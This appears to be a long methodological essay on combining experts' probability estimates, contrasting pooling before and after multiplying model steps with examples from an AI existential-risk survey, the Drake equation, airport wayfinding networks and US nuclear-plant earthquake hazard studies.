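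| Step, each conditional on the ones before | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
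| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the column | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the whole question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The author chose the geometric mean of odds for each step because an ordinary mean barely changes when an answer moves from 99 to 99.99 percent. For three people who answer 50, 99 and 99.99 percent, the ordinary mean is 83 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 99 percent. When many answers are above 50 percent and some are close to certainty, the geometric mean of odds is usually higher. In reply to a reader's question, the author recalculated with ordinary means, and the product fell to 9.74 percent. The ordinary means are about 10 percent lower per step on average, but over six steps this nearly halves the result.

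### Recombining estimates of alien life

The simulation method comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018). The Fermi paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that other civilizations seem likely, yet we see no sign of any. The Drake equation estimates the number of these civilizations by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, and how long a detectable civilization lasts. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox arises because people use a single number for each factor, even though some factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

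In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilization arises around a given star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor has the middle value of 0.1, the probability is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 percent of the time. The mean number of civilizations is still 100, because the draws are independent, but a minority of runs with many civilizations accounts for most of that mean. In half of the runs, the expected number is below nine.

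Sandberg and colleagues then did something similar with published estimates. For each factor in the Drake equation, they picked one estimate at random from the literature, multiplied the picks, and repeated this many times. The results had a mean of 53 million civilizations and a median of 100, and 30 percent were below one. They concluded that people who take the literature seriously shouldn't be greatly surprised if we are alone in the galaxy.

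This is mixed-expert sampling with publications in place of experts, and it creates combinations of estimates that no author proposed. The lowest published estimate of the number of civilizations was about 0.0003, yet 10 percent of the recombined estimates were below one in 10 billion. The paper also mentions that published results tend to fall into an optimistic and a pessimistic school. If authors are optimistic or pessimistic about several factors at once, random mixing removes that correlation. The paper's argument also rests on estimates of the uncertainty in each factor that Sandberg and colleagues made from the science. For the emergence of life, they used a range of 200 orders of magnitude.

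### The same method applied to AI

The AI simulation mixes the survey's respondents in the same way, and each run gives one possible risk. Just over half of the 5,000 runs gave a risk below 3 percent, and about 5 percent gave a risk of 50 percent or more. The author concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent.

Most runs come out low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and a sixth answer of 100 percent wouldn't change the product. The author infers that people who ignore this effect overestimate the risk. But the effect doesn't lower the mean, because a few very high runs balance the many low ones. As expected with mixed-expert sampling, the simulated risks averaged 9.65 percent, almost the same as the 9.74 percent from multiplying the ordinary means. Skipped questions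 and random variation could explain the difference.

The author later multiplied each respondent's own six answers as well, which makes it possible to compare three procedures.

| Procedure | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Mix respondents' answers, multiply, then average | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Keep each respondent's answers together, multiply, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

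The geometric mean of odds gives the highest figure in the table when applied before multiplying and the lowest when applied afterwards. Answers close to 100 percent pull it up before multiplying, but afterwards most of the numbers are small and the smallest ones pull it down.

For the simulated risks, the choice of average changes the result by a factor of six. Mixing answers from different respondents, instead of keeping each respondent's answers together, has a smaller effect but still lowers the ordinary mean from 17.3 to 9.7 percent.

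The 1.6 percent figure also departs from the method it is based on. In the toy example about aliens, the 21 percent chance of an empty galaxy is an ordinary average over the simulated galaxies. The equivalent for AI is the ordinary average of the simulated risks, 9.65 percent. Uncertainty makes an empty galaxy much more likely because a galaxy can be empty even when the average number of civilizations is large. In the AI survey, each simulation run already gives a probability of catastrophe, so independent uncertainty about the steps does not change the overall probability.

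### Are the respondents' answers related?

One reader objected to the mixing with an example of two equally trusted people. The first gives all six steps 10 percent and the second gives them all 99 percent, so their products are one in a million and 94 percent. The mean of these products is 47 percent, but a simulation that mixes the two people's answers across steps gives a mean of only 2.6 percent. The reader thought that AI researchers do differ in this way, with some more optimistic at every step, and that someone who turns out to be wrong about the first step should lose influence over the others.

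The author had already acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and called this the strongest objection. In reply, the author published the correlations between respondents' answers. There were more correlations than chance would produce, mostly involving the difficulty of alignment, but the author judged them too weak to change the conclusion.

Correlations too weak to be statistically significant can still add up. With 42 respondents, a correlation between two steps has to reach about 0.30 to be significant. Suppose every pair of steps had a correlation of 0.25, and the standard deviation at each step was 45 percent of the mean. Six steps have 15 pairs, so the relative covariances would add up to 15 × 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.76. Keeping each person's answers together would then raise the mean by roughly three-quarters.

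Another reader suggested a more direct test, comparing the simulated risks with the products of each respondent's own answers, which produced the third row of the table. The author estimated from it that correlation might be lowering the result by about half, but didn't consider this fatal when the uncertainty already spanned orders of magnitude. The difference would have mattered to the Future Fund, though, because 9.7 percent is well below its own estimate of 15 percent and 17.3 percent is above it.

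The geometric mean hardly responds to this problem, so it is a poor way to check for it. The plain geometric mean of the products is the same whether you pool before or after multiplying, and the geometric mean of odds behaves almost identically when the products are small. The geometric mean of odds rises somewhat when the answers stay together, from 1.6 to 2.3 percent here, because more of the products are then large.

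### How much depends on a few low answers

The geometric mean of odds doesn't work with answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent, so the author changed them to 1 and 99 percent. The author admits that this treats an answer of 99.9 percent as more certain than one of 100 percent. If the author had replaced zeros with 0.01 percent instead, each zero would have lowered the 1.6 percent figure by about a tenth, while the ordinary mean would hardly have changed.

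Removing outliers had a larger effect. At a reader's suggestion, the author dropped the highest and lowest 10 percent of answers at each step and reran the simulation, which raised the geometric mean of odds to about 7 percent. Without the lowest answers, only the step about disempowerment still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more. The author accepted this as an important limitation and doubted whether anyone knows enough about the other steps to justify such narrow ranges. The headline result therefore depends on a small number of people who strongly doubted one step or another.

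*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* includes several checks of its own:

- With only the 14 experts, 35 to 40 percent of the runs fell below 3 percent, compared with about half for the full survey.
- The share was similar with the answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers, after the author multiplied their odds by 1.5 to approximate the Future Fund's question. The author describes this adjustment as ad hoc.
- When the author varied Carlsmith's own probabilities by no more than 1 percent, the simulation gave almost the same answer as simple multiplication.
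- When the author merged the steps into four, very low risks became less common but the geometric mean barely changed.

The third check confirms that the low results come from wide disagreement rather than a calculation error. Only the fourth tests the effect of correlation. It keeps each person's answers together within the merged steps but still mixes them between the four steps left after merging, so it preserves only a few of the 15 links. It also reports the average least sensitive to those links.

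### When is the geometric mean of odds appropriate?

Readers also argued about whether the geometric mean of odds was the right way to summarize the simulation. It has a good record for combining forecasts. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues found it more accurate than the ordinary mean or the median for combining 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.122 for the ordinary mean.

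Part of this advantage may come from correcting underconfidence. The geometric mean of odds tends to give more extreme probabilities than the ordinary mean, which helps when a group's forecasts are too close to 50 percent. In a further comparison on Metaculus, both averages were adjusted away from 50 percent by whatever amount worked best in hindsight. Their squared errors were then the same, but the geometric mean of odds still did slightly better on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

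*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues instead for the ordinary mean. It considers someone who knows nothing about a subject, hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another, and doesn't know which to trust. The ordinary mean is 5.5 percent and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2 percent. There is a case for the lower figure if the experts have different evidence and each has thought about the whole question, but if exactly one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, the answer is 5.5 percent.

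The simulated risks are closer to the second case, since the author treats each run as a world we might live in. The overall probability of a catastrophe is then the ordinary mean of the possible risks, with each weighted by the chance that it is the true one. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 50 percent. The probability of catastrophe is 25.5 percent, so a ticket that pays $100 if it happens is worth $25.50. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 9.1 percent, and someone who sold tickets for $9.10 would lose an average of $16.40 on each.

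The same applies to spending on safety. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would prevent a $100 million loss. One expert gives the loss a 10 percent probability, the other gives it one in a billion, and the buyer trusts them equally. The ordinary mean is 5 percent, so the safeguard saves $5 million on average and is worth buying. The second expert's estimate is so low that it pulls the geometric mean of odds down to about 0.001 percent, which makes the safeguard worth only about $1,000.

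But the ordinary mean can also mislead if the analyst puts it into a further calculation. Suppose two equally trusted experts estimate the chance of a serious attack in a given year at 10 percent and 0.1 percent, and the analyst wants the probability of ten years without one. The experts' estimates imply 35 percent and 99 percent, which average to 67 percent. Averaging the yearly estimates first gives 60 percent with the ordinary mean and 90 percent with the geometric mean of odds. Neither is right, so the analyst has to do the calculation for each expert before averaging.

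One defender of the geometric mean of odds thought the real mistake was mixing the respondents, and would have applied the mean to each person's total risk instead. The result is 2.3 percent if each total is the product of the person's six answers, but 23.2 percent if it is the person's direct answer. The two results would be the same if everyone's direct answer matched the product of their six answers. Skipped questions are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, so many respondents probably thought the whole scenario much more likely than their answers for the individual steps implied, as some of the superforecasters did. The author had described the answers as fairly consistent, but he based that on comparing 23.2 percent with 18.7 percent, the product of the group's averages.

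In replies to readers, the author expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and said that the spread of the risks mattered more than any average. For example, a homeowner might learn that a careless electrician wired some houses in the neighborhood, giving each a 50 percent chance of fire per year, compared with 1 percent for the others. It would be worth finding out who wired the house before deciding whether to sell or rewire it. Similarly, the author wants funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

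That is reasonable advice when someone can find out, but the survey is weak evidence about how the possible risks are distributed, because it asked each person for only one probability per step. Someone who is sure that a step has a 50 percent chance gives the same answer as someone who thinks the step is equally likely to be nearly certain or nearly impossible. If all 42 people had answered 50 percent at every step, every run would have given a risk of 1.6 percent, however unsure they were.

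## What happened when other fields compared or chose between the two orders?

Farr and colleagues, whose airport network was an earlier example, pooled one set of expert answers both before and after running them through a large model. Earthquake specialists had to choose between the two orders in the 1980s, when they estimated the danger to American nuclear plants, and they changed part of their method a few years later.

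### An airport model run both ways

The airport network has 49 nodes and 58 arrows, and its final node represents whether people find their way effectively. The "experts" were 99 people who answered an online survey, 85 of them experienced travelers. Farr and colleagues weighted their answers equally because they saw wayfinding as a personal experience.

For node pooling, the team averaged the 99 answers for each entry in the probability tables and ran a single network. For output pooling, it built and ran 99 networks, then averaged their results at six nodes.

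| Node | Node pooling | Output pooling | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayfinding is effective | 80.6% | 75.2% | −5.4 |
| Human factors are good | 80.3% | 70.8% | −9.5 |
| Environmental factors are good | 77.0% | 76.7% | −0.3 |
| Communication is effective | 81.2% | 74.2% | −7.0 |
| The route is simple | 68.9% | 65.1% | −3.8 |
| Visual elements are good | 70.9% | 81.9% | +11.0 |

"Human factors" covers things such as anxiety and spatial skills, and "environmental factors" covers terminal design and route complexity. The gap is large for human factors, where the respondents' networks differed most, and almost zero for environmental factors, where they differed least. This fits the earlier result that the gap shrinks as experts agree more.

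The rows for communication and visual elements may contain a misprint. If one of the paper's tables has those two columns swapped, the figures become 81.2 and 81.9 percent for visual elements, and 70.9 and 74.2 percent for communication. Some of the differences in the node-pooling table are certainly wrong, since they don't match the probabilities printed next to them.

The two methods also disagree about which travelers have better human factors:

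| Human factors are good | Node pooling | Output pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| Men | 83.7% | 68.1% |
| Inexperienced travelers | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Experienced travelers | 81.4% | 70.1% |

Men come out ahead with node pooling and women with output pooling. The results are compatible because the rows measure different things. In the pooled network, the team set the gender node to "female", which gives the average view of women held by all 99 respondents, men included. With separate networks, it averaged the results for the 46 women who responded, which gives the women's own view. A risk modeler could use the second method to see whether, say, security specialists and AI researchers expect different losses, which a network containing only pooled numbers can't show.

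The order Farr and colleagues recommend depends on the purpose. They say node pooling is faster and makes it easier to test scenarios, check sensitivity and reason backward from an effect to its causes, since there is only one network to change and standard software can handle it. Output pooling takes more work, because the analyst has to run every change through all 99 networks, but it shows how widely the respondents differ. The extra computing grows only in proportion to the number of experts, and the networks can run in parallel.

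They also object that node pooling loses the network's conditional independence structure. But as explained earlier, pooling the tables keeps the arrows and loses the record of which answers came from the same person.

### Disagreement as measurement error

A follow-up paper, *Combining opinions for use in Bayesian Networks* (Farr, Mengersen and colleagues, 2019), gives a smaller example that makes the source of the gap easy to see. Five experts estimate the probability of X, and the probability of Y with and without X.

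| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X happens | 80% | 70% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| Y happens if X does | 60% | 70% | 60% | 80% | 40% | 62% |
| Y happens if X doesn't | 50% | 30% | 60% | 50% | 80% | 54% |
| Y happens | 58% | 58% | 60% | 74% | 60% | 62% |

Output pooling averages the last row to get 62 percent. Node pooling uses the averages in the last column and gets 0.68 × 0.62 + 0.32 × 0.54 = 59.4 percent.

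To see why, let x be an expert's probability for X, and let y₁ and y₀ be the probabilities of Y with and without it. The expert's probability for Y is then

y₀ + x(y₁ − y₀)

Only the second term is a product of two numbers the experts disagree about, so the gap is the covariance between x and y₁ − y₀, the difference X makes to the probability of Y. The experts who think X likely also tend to think it makes Y more likely, while expert 5, who gives X the lowest probability, thinks it makes Y much less likely. The covariance, and so the gap, is 2.6 points. If the experts agreed about how much X changes the probability of Y, the two orders would give the same result even if they disagreed about everything else.

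The same formula is a reason to be careful with the airport results. If the human factors node had a single yes-or-no parent, a gap of 9.5 points would require standard deviations of about 31 points in both x and y₁ − y₀, even if the two were perfectly correlated. Smaller covariances across several parents could add up to the same gap, but Farr and colleagues don't trace it to particular nodes.

The follow-up paper proposes a third method, which treats each expert's probability as an imprecise measurement of a true value. It works as follows:

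1. Run each expert's network separately and record the probability at each node of interest.
2. Assume that these probabilities scatter around a common value for each node, measured in log odds so that the results stay between 0 and 1.
3. Give each expert a personal error at every node, and let the errors be related where an arrow joins two nodes.
4. Estimate the common values, with a probability distribution for each.

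For expert i and node j, the expected answer has log odds of

μⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the common value and εᵢⱼ is the expert's error. Since the method starts from each expert's outputs, it is closer to output pooling than to node pooling. It improves on a simple average by also estimating how uncertain the consensus is.

The paper tried it on the last three nodes of the airport network:

| Node | Node pooling | Output pooling | Measurement-error model |
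|---|---|---|---|
| Human factors are good | 70.8% | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| Environmental factors are good | 76.8% | 76.8% | 75.9% |
| Wayfinding is effective | 75.2% | 75.5% | about 75.5% |

The gap between the two orders for wayfinding is now only 0.3 points, compared with 5.4 in the full network. The paper doesn't explain the change. The probabilities for human and environmental factors came from running each respondent's own network, and their averages match the output-pooled figures from the earlier paper. The team had therefore carried each person's answers through most of the model before pooling anything. This probably explains the smaller gap, since the order could matter in only one remaining step.

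The method doesn't yet work for large models. The full airport network would need 107 parameters just for the errors and their links, which is too many to estimate from 99 respondents. The method also assumes that there is a single true value. For the two safeguards, it would therefore treat 0.9 and 0.1 as two poor measurements of a value in between, although one of the experts may be right. Farr and colleagues add that if all the experts are biased, the stated uncertainty can't be trusted.

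### Earthquakes at nuclear plants

In the early 1980s, the US Geological Survey advised the NRC that a large earthquake like the one in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might strike elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. The NRC then funded Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate how often ground shaking would exceed various levels at 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes how the laboratory combined its experts' judgments and later revised the results.

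Livermore used two panels. Eleven seismicity experts drew maps of earthquake zones and estimated how often earthquakes of each size would occur in each zone. Five ground-motion experts provided models of how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Livermore paired each seismicity expert's input with each ground-motion expert's input, making 55 pairs, and used Monte Carlo simulation to get a distribution of the hazard for each pair.

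This is output pooling with pairs of experts instead of individuals, much like drawing one geneticist and one cardiologist per run in the health model described earlier.

EPRI made its own estimates for 56 of the sites on behalf of the plants' owners. It used six teams of earth scientists instead of 11 individuals, and a small group of analysts chose and weighted three ground-motion models. EPRI calculated the hazard for each model separately and then averaged the results, so it too pooled the ground-motion models after running the calculation.

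The studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but Livermore's mean hazards were consistently higher, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The medians differed much less. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, explained that when results span several orders of magnitude, the largest ones mostly determine their arithmetic mean.

Both studies pooled ground motion in the same order, so that order can't explain the disagreement. Livermore first attributed it to differences in the inputs, including the ground-motion models and the minimum size of earthquake counted. That didn't explain why competent scientists had chosen such different inputs. Livermore later traced the problem to the way it had questioned its experts.

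### A question that experts could not answer well

Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log N = a − bm

Here N is the number of earthquakes and m is their magnitude. Livermore had asked its seismicity experts to estimate a and b in each zone, and to give their uncertainty about both. Sobel reports that this produced very large uncertainties about big earthquakes.

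The two numbers, *a* and *b*, are hard to judge separately because they are usually correlated. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) point out in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the analyst has to specify how likely a high *a* is to occur with a high *b*. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI had set up their committee after the two studies disagreed.

Suppose records show that a zone has one magnitude-4 earthquake a year, so that a = 4b, but an expert thinks b could be either 0.8 or 1.2. If b is 0.8, a is 3.2 and the expected rate of magnitude-7 earthquakes is one in 250 years. If b is 1.2, a is 4.8 and the rate is one in 4,000 years. The average is about one in 470 years. A simulation that draws a and b independently will sometimes combine a = 4.8 with b = 0.8, which implies a magnitude-7 earthquake every six years. That one impossible combination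 raises the average rate to about one in 25 years, 19 times the correct average.

This is the problem of linked uncertainty within a single expert's answers, which single-expert sampling doesn't solve. Ignoring a correlation can raise the estimated risk as well as lower it. Here, a high *a* raises the rate of large earthquakes and a high *b* reduces it, so their effects partly cancel when the two rise together.

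When Livermore interviewed its experts again in 1992, it replaced the questions about a and b with questions about the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes, one small and one closer to the largest they thought possible. The experts could also look at curves based on the historical record. Their preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty fell significantly at every magnitude.

The new seismicity answers cut the mean hazard by a factor of about five at a peak acceleration of 0.2g (a fifth of gravity). The new ground-motion answers cut it by a factor of one to ten, depending on the site. Together, the two changes cut the mean by a factor of 5 to 30. The National Research Council panel considered the remaining differences from EPRI's results small enough, given the uncertainties.

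### When pooling first made no difference

Livermore also changed when it pooled the experts' judgments for ground motion. Participants in a workshop on expert judgment recommended combining the ground-motion experts' answers before calculating the hazard, so the laboratory merged the answers into one composite model. Sobel reports that the hazard estimates were the same with the composite as with the individual experts' models.

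For the mean, this is what the arithmetic predicts. Suppose only one kind of earthquake threatens a plant. Seismicity expert i gives it an annual rate of rᵢ, and ground-motion expert j gives a probability gⱼ that it will shake the plant too hard. If all 55 pairs have equal weight, their average is

(1/55) × Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢgⱼ = (average of r) × (average of g)

The left side pools the outputs and the right side pools the inputs. They are equal because each seismicity expert is paired with each ground-motion expert equally often, which makes the covariance between the panels zero. Adding more kinds of earthquakes adds more terms of the same form. The percentiles could still change if the composite did not record which answers came from the same ground-motion expert.

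The same would hold for a model of biological attacks if the analyst paired every biologist with every AI specialist. But the pairing would hide any link between the two groups' errors, for example if both were too pessimistic because they had read the same reports.

### One expert out of five

Equal weights caused another problem in earthquake studies. Budnitz and colleagues warn that a single expert who gives an indefensibly high probability can dominate the pooled result, and that this had happened in some studies. In one study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale would occur throughout the northwestern United States.

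Suppose four experts put the annual chance of severe shaking at one in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 100. With equal weights, the mean is about one in 500, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for more than 99 percent of it. Budnitz and colleagues suggest asking how many people in the whole field would agree with the outlier. If one in a hundred would, a weight of 1 percent represents the field better than 20 percent does. The mean then falls to about one in 9,100, which is about 11 times the majority's estimate and about one-eighteenth of the equal-weight mean.

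An expert whose estimate is far below the others has little effect on the mean, so Budnitz and colleagues see no need to debate that expert's weight. This is practical, but it means analysts will examine alarming opinions more closely than reassuring ones. If most experts have overlooked a danger, reducing the high outlier's weight could remove the only correct answer.

The committee concluded that hazard studies differed mainly because of their procedures rather than their science. It noted that analysts can combine experts' judgments about ground motion, about the final hazard, or both, but it gave more attention to how the experts work together. It recommended that a small team lead the experts through several meetings on the most difficult issues and take responsibility for the combined result. It said experts should evaluate all the credible models instead of defending their own, and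 then estimate the range of views in the wider field. It strongly opposed having someone combine the judgments by applying a formula mechanically and giving the experts no feedback.

In the committee's trial workshops, experts still disagreed about which single ground-motion model they would use. But when they divided weights among all the models, their weights were very similar. If every expert's answer covers the range of credible models, the experts' averages will be closer together and the order of pooling will matter less.

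The National Research Council panel recommended treating the committee's mathematical methods for combining expert opinions as examples rather than rules. It suggested that combining opinions by judgment may be at least as valid.

### Which order is more accurate?

None of the airport or earthquake studies compares the two orders' results with what happened. The revised earthquake estimates agree better with EPRI's, but both could be wrong. An airport could check Farr and colleagues' results fairly cheaply by recording how often passengers find their way. If "effective" had a clear definition, following about 250 passengers would usually be enough to distinguish 80.6 from 75.2 percent.

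For rare events, such a test is almost impossible. Suppose one order gives a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of severe shaking at a plant and the other gives 2 in 10,000. Telling them apart by the same standard would take about 80,000 years of observations at one site. With 69 sites, it would take more than 1,100 years, and longer if one earthquake can shake several sites. AI risk modelers have even less usable data, since the technology and the attackers change from year to year.

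The forecasting results described earlier don't show which order works better. The tests on 69 geopolitical questions and 847 Metaculus questions compared ways of averaging answers to a single question, so there were no model steps to pool before or after.

Forecasters could test the two orders directly on common events that happen in steps. For example, each forecaster could estimate the chance that a bill passes one chamber of a legislature and the chance that it then passes the other. Researchers could pool the answers in both orders and score the results against what the legislature did. If the two orders typically gave probabilities as far apart as 25 and 41 percent, about 40 unrelated bills might be enough to show that one of them was wrong. The result might not carry over to catastrophes, because experts who learn the outcome of every vote can correct a habit of estimating too high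 or too low at every step.

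## Which order and which rule suit which purpose?

Nobody has scored the two orders against real outcomes, so an analyst has to choose between them on other grounds, mainly why the experts disagree, which questions each expert can answer, and what the result is for.

### Rival accounts and noisy readings

The experts in the two-safeguard example may have given failure probabilities of 90 and 10 percent because one thinks AI systems will soon find almost any software flaw and the other thinks they won't. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, output pooling gives the correct risk, 41 percent.

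But perhaps each safeguard fails half the time, and one expert guessed 40 points too high for both and the other 40 points too low. Node pooling then gives the correct risk, 25 percent, because the errors cancel at each node. Multiplying each expert's answers first makes the pessimist's error much larger than the optimist's, so the errors no longer cancel when the results are averaged.

The same thing happens in larger panels. Suppose nine experts estimate two probabilities that are both really 50 percent. Their errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the errors at the two nodes have a correlation of 0.5 because some experts tend to guess high. On average, output pooling overstates the 25 percent risk by 2 points, while node pooling overstates it by only 0.2. So it is worth keeping a correlation between experts' answers if it reflects a real difference in outlook, and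 averaging it away if it just comes from a habit of guessing high or low.

It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone whether experts differ because their estimates are imprecise or because they hold rival accounts, but their reasons can help. If two experts agree about what AI systems will be able to do but give 40 and 55 percent for one step of an attack, the gap is probably just imprecision. Experts who disagree about whether AI systems will run whole attacks unaided hold rival accounts, and their answers will differ at many steps for that same reason. Most panels contain both kinds of disagreement.

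Another advantage of output pooling is that every set of inputs reflects what one expert believes, so an analyst can ask that expert to defend it or to update it after an incident. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many surveys of climate and energy experts, advised in a 2014 talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, that analysts should "definitely not" combine experts' distributions before putting them into a non-linear model. A chain of multiplied probabilities is non-linear, so this advice rules out node pooling for most of the models described here. The advice is stricter than the arithmetic requires, because the order makes no difference when the experts disagree about only one node.

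### When nobody knows the whole chain

Output pooling requires every expert to answer at every node. In AI risk, that can mean asking a virologist about language models and a programmer about viruses. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both AI and the field at risk, and that such people are very rare.

Node pooling lets specialists answer only the questions they know about, but the benefit comes from how the experts are weighted, not from averaging their answers. For example, a biologist might correctly give a biological step a probability of 20 percent and guess 50 percent for an AI step they know nothing about. An AI specialist might correctly give the AI step 20 percent and guess 50 percent for the biological step.

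| Method | Probability that both steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4% |
| Node pooling, each specialist alone on their own step | 4% |
| Output pooling, equal weights | 10% |
| Node pooling, equal weights | 12.3% |

With equal weights, node pooling does slightly worse than output pooling here, so an analyst who chooses node pooling because the experts are specialists should be ready to say which experts get more weight at which nodes.

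In the nuclear emergency system that Leonelli and Smith describe, each panel is given all the weight on its own subject and can revise its part without consulting the others. They think this helps the person who has to order an evacuation, because that person can tell a regulator or the public that each probability came from the people best qualified to give it. They also warn that the combined system can become incoherent unless it meets certain conditions.

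Input pooling lets the analyst revise one table alone, which is useful when evidence arrives piecemeal. If a company measures how many phishing emails its filters stop, the analyst changes that table and leaves the rest. Output pooling is nearly as easy to update when the data establish the value, because the analyst can overwrite that node in every expert's answers. If the data leave the value uncertain, each expert has to decide how much to revise their own estimate.

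The main weakness of node pooling is still that it treats whether an expert is right at one node as unrelated to whether they are right at the next. That is hard to justify when both steps depend on how capable AI systems become.

### Leaving the experts unpooled

Some researchers would rather not pool at all. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argues that pooling is seldom appropriate, because the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. Equal weighting treats that share as a probability. If the organizer of the two-safeguard exercise invited a second optimist, who had learned everything from the first, the pooled estimate would fall from 41 to 28 percent with output pooling and from 25 to 13 percent with node pooling, even though nobody had learned anything new about the safeguards.

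This objection is stronger if the panel is chosen as Morgan advises, to include every major school of thought rather than to be a representative sample. A view held by 5 percent of the field might then be held by one panelist in five. Morgan generally prefers to show the range of the experts' judgments, because a combined distribution may represent nobody's opinion when the experts have very different models of the science.

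A single summary can also hide how worried some experts are. In *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, Morgan gives the example of a survey about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north, might collapse. The individual answers gave a very different impression from the usual consensus statements. He suggests that people writing international climate assessments record their own judgments before they start on a joint one.

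*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, found slight to considerable differences between its experts and similarly suggests analyzing separately how each judgment affects the assessment. If the same restoration plan comes out best under every expert's judgments, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

A regulator applying a limit has to say yes or no, and any rule that turns several experts' outputs into one verdict is a pooling rule. Requiring every expert's output to be under the limit means pooling with the maximum. Requiring most of them to be under it means pooling with the median, if the number of experts is odd. A regulator who looks at the separate results and decides intuitively is also pooling, but by a rule that nobody else can check.

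The experts' separate results are enough to decide whether to grant permission when they all fall on the same side of the limit. If every expert's output is below the limit, so are the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median of those outputs. Node pooling can still exceed it. For example, two experts who each distrusted a different safeguard both put the risk at 9 percent, but node pooling gave 25 percent. It would be odd to refuse permission because of a number higher than every expert's own estimate, unless the analyst had reason to think that each expert was right about the safeguard they distrusted.

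Whether to pool also depends on what the exercise is for. Cooke (2007) distinguishes three goals: a census of opinion, a political consensus and a rational consensus. A census needs only the separate answers. In a political consensus, weights reflect the interests people represent. In a rational consensus, the participants agree on a method before they know its result, and they accept that result for the purpose at hand even if it differs from what each of them believes. A risk threshold needs something like a rational consensus.

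### Three rules for a rare catastrophe

Once an analyst has decided to pool, the choice of average can matter more than the order, especially for rare events, where experts' answers often differ by factors of ten or more. For example, three experts might put the probability of a catastrophe at 10, 1 and 0.01 percent. The table shows the three pools of these answers and how each pool changes when one expert gives a different answer.

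| Experts' answers | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 1%, 0.01% | 3.7% | 0.48% | 1% |
| Lowest falls to 0.0001% | 3.7% | 0.10% | 1% |
| Highest rises to 30% | 10.3% | 0.75% | 1% |
| Middle rises to 5% | 5.0% | 0.83% | 5% |

The linear pool depends mostly on the highest answer, which supplies 91 percent of the total in the first row. With three equally weighted experts, it can never be less than a third of the highest estimate, however confident the other two experts are. The logarithmic pool responds to ratios, so a hundredfold drop in the lowest answer cuts the pooled result by a factor of almost five. The median doesn't change when the highest answer rises or the lowest falls. With a limit of 2 percent, the original three answers would fail under the linear pool and pass under the other two rules.

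There is a good case for the linear pool when a limit is meant to prevent disasters. If one of the three experts is right and nobody knows which, the pool's 3.7 percent is the correct probability. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that threshold decisions may call for cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates. Risk models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, so their totals may well be too low. The linear pool is on the cautious side, but its result isn't an upper bound, since one expert's estimate is nearly three times as high. A single alarmist can also raise the result a lot, which is why the earthquake committee wanted to examine high outliers closely.

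The logarithmic pool is better when each expert has considered the whole question and has good evidence that the others lack. An engineer who has found a physical reason why an accident can't happen should be able to lower the pooled estimate substantially. Neyman and Roughgarden match the linear pool to the quadratic scoring rule and the logarithmic pool to the logarithmic rule, and these rules treat small probabilities very differently. If the catastrophe occurred, the quadratic rule would score an expert who said 1 percent only 0.04 higher than one who said 0.01 percent, on a scale from −1 to 1. The logarithmic rule would score the first expert 4.6 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 100.

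However, very few people can justify a figure as low as 0.01 percent for something as new as an AI catastrophe. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the third expert's reasoning is mistaken, and that the risk would be 5 percent in that case. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 percent, so the expert should have said about 0.11 percent, 11 times the stated figure. This correction more than doubles the logarithmic pool, to 1.1 percent, and leaves the linear pool at 3.7 percent. An analyst who uses the logarithmic pool should therefore ask for the reasons behind the lowest answers as carefully as the earthquake committee did for the highest ones.

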